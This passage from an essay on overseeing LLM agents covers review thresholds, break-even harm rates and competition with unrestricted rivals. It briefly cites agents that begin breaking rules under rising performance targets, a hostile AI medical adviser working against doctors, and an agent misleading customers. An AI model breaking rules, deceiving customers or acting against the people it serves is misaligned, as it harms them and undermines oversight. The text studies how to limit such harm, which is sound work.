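Accuracy is a poor guide to how much review an agent needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) gives a cost formula that adds the cost of automated decisions, the extra cost of each decision passed to a person, and a penalty for each error that no person saw. Passing more decisions to people raises the total extra cost and lowers the total penalty.

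Firms can decide which deals to review by borrowing a practice from sales departments, where salespeople can often give discounts up to a set percentage but need a supervisor's approval for more. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, extend the delegation model to include reviews that cost money, and find that a rule of this kind is best if reviews are cheap enough. The agent decides freely up to a threshold and can ask for a review when it wants to go well beyond it. They also find that reviewing everything is never best, however little the reviews cost.

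When reviews cost more, the owner can sometimes do better by reviewing only medium-sized requests. This requires the owner to stick to decisions that look wrong afterwards. Halac and Yared show that an owner who cannot do that should keep to the threshold rule whenever reviews are worth having. Reviews in their model always reveal the truth, so an owner who copies the rule should review the recorded offers rather than the agent's account of them.

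### Harms too rare to estimate

The calculation depends on q, which nobody knows, but an owner can estimate it well enough when losses are moderate. If a firm checks 120 deals carefully and finds no harmful act, it can be about 95% confident that q is below the break-even point of 2.5%. For rare disasters, collecting enough deals takes too long. With a loss of $50,000 and the other values unchanged, the break-even point is 0.025%, or one deal in 4,000, and the firm would need about 12,000 clean deals for the same confidence.

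Published incidents do not fill this gap. Khan warns that the 63 cases show the failure recurs but don't establish how common it is, because the catalogue includes only deployments where something went wrong. An agent's past compliance also may not predict its later behavior. When Ling and colleagues ran agents for 30 periods with rising performance targets, some that had followed the rules at first began to break them.

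An owner without an estimate of q can still use the formula to calculate the break-even rate and judge whether q is likely to be above or below it. Few owners would need data to reject a restriction that breaks even at 20%, but if the break-even rate is one in 4,000, few could be confident that q is lower.

When even that question has no clear answer, the owner can limit the possible damage. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study a medical adviser that might be an AI system working against the doctor. Suppose 25% of patients need a treatment, and the system receives only a fact that separates 1% of patients from the rest. A hostile system can then cause at most 1% of patients to be treated wrongly. More information would increase both the good a loyal system could do and the harm a hostile one could do.

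A firm could similarly give an unrestricted agent 10 of its 1,000 deals. If no deal can lose more than $500, the firm can lose at most $5,000 on those ten. It restricts the other 990 because it doesn't know q, which costs it $4,950 in performance. The firm can check the ten unrestricted deals closely and give the agent more as evidence builds up.

### Rivals with unrestricted agents

Another objection is that an owner who restricts an agent will lose business to rivals who don't restrict theirs. Rivals can raise c. If their agents win customers that the agent would have kept without the restriction, c might double to $10 per deal, which would double the break-even point to 5%. An owner should therefore measure c again as other firms' agents improve, as agents did in the supply-chain league.

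But rivals bear the cost of their own agents' mistakes. At q = 3%, a rival with an unrestricted agent loses $12 per deal to harmful acts that nobody catches. The restricted firm loses $6 to such acts and $5 in performance, a total of $11, so it can charge slightly less. At q = 2%, the rival loses $8 and the restricted firm loses $9, so the rival can charge less. If c already includes the business lost to rivals, competition gives no further reason to drop a restriction that passes the test.

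The advantage may take years to show. Suppose harmful acts occur in one deal in 1,000 and cost $15,000 each. The restriction still gains $6 per deal and costs $5, but an unrestricted rival that makes 200 deals a year has an 82% chance of having no harmful act in a given year. Most unrestricted rivals will therefore look better run in any one year, and a manager whose bonus depends on that year's results will be tempted to copy them.

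Competition is a bigger problem when someone else bears part of the loss. If $300 of the $500 falls on a customer the agent misled, the firm's own loss is $200 and its break-even point rises from 2.5% to 6.25%. Between those two rates, restriction would prevent more harm than it costs, but a firm that adopted it alone would be at a disadvantage. A law that made firms pay for the harm their agents cause would remove this gap by raising each firm's loss back to $500.
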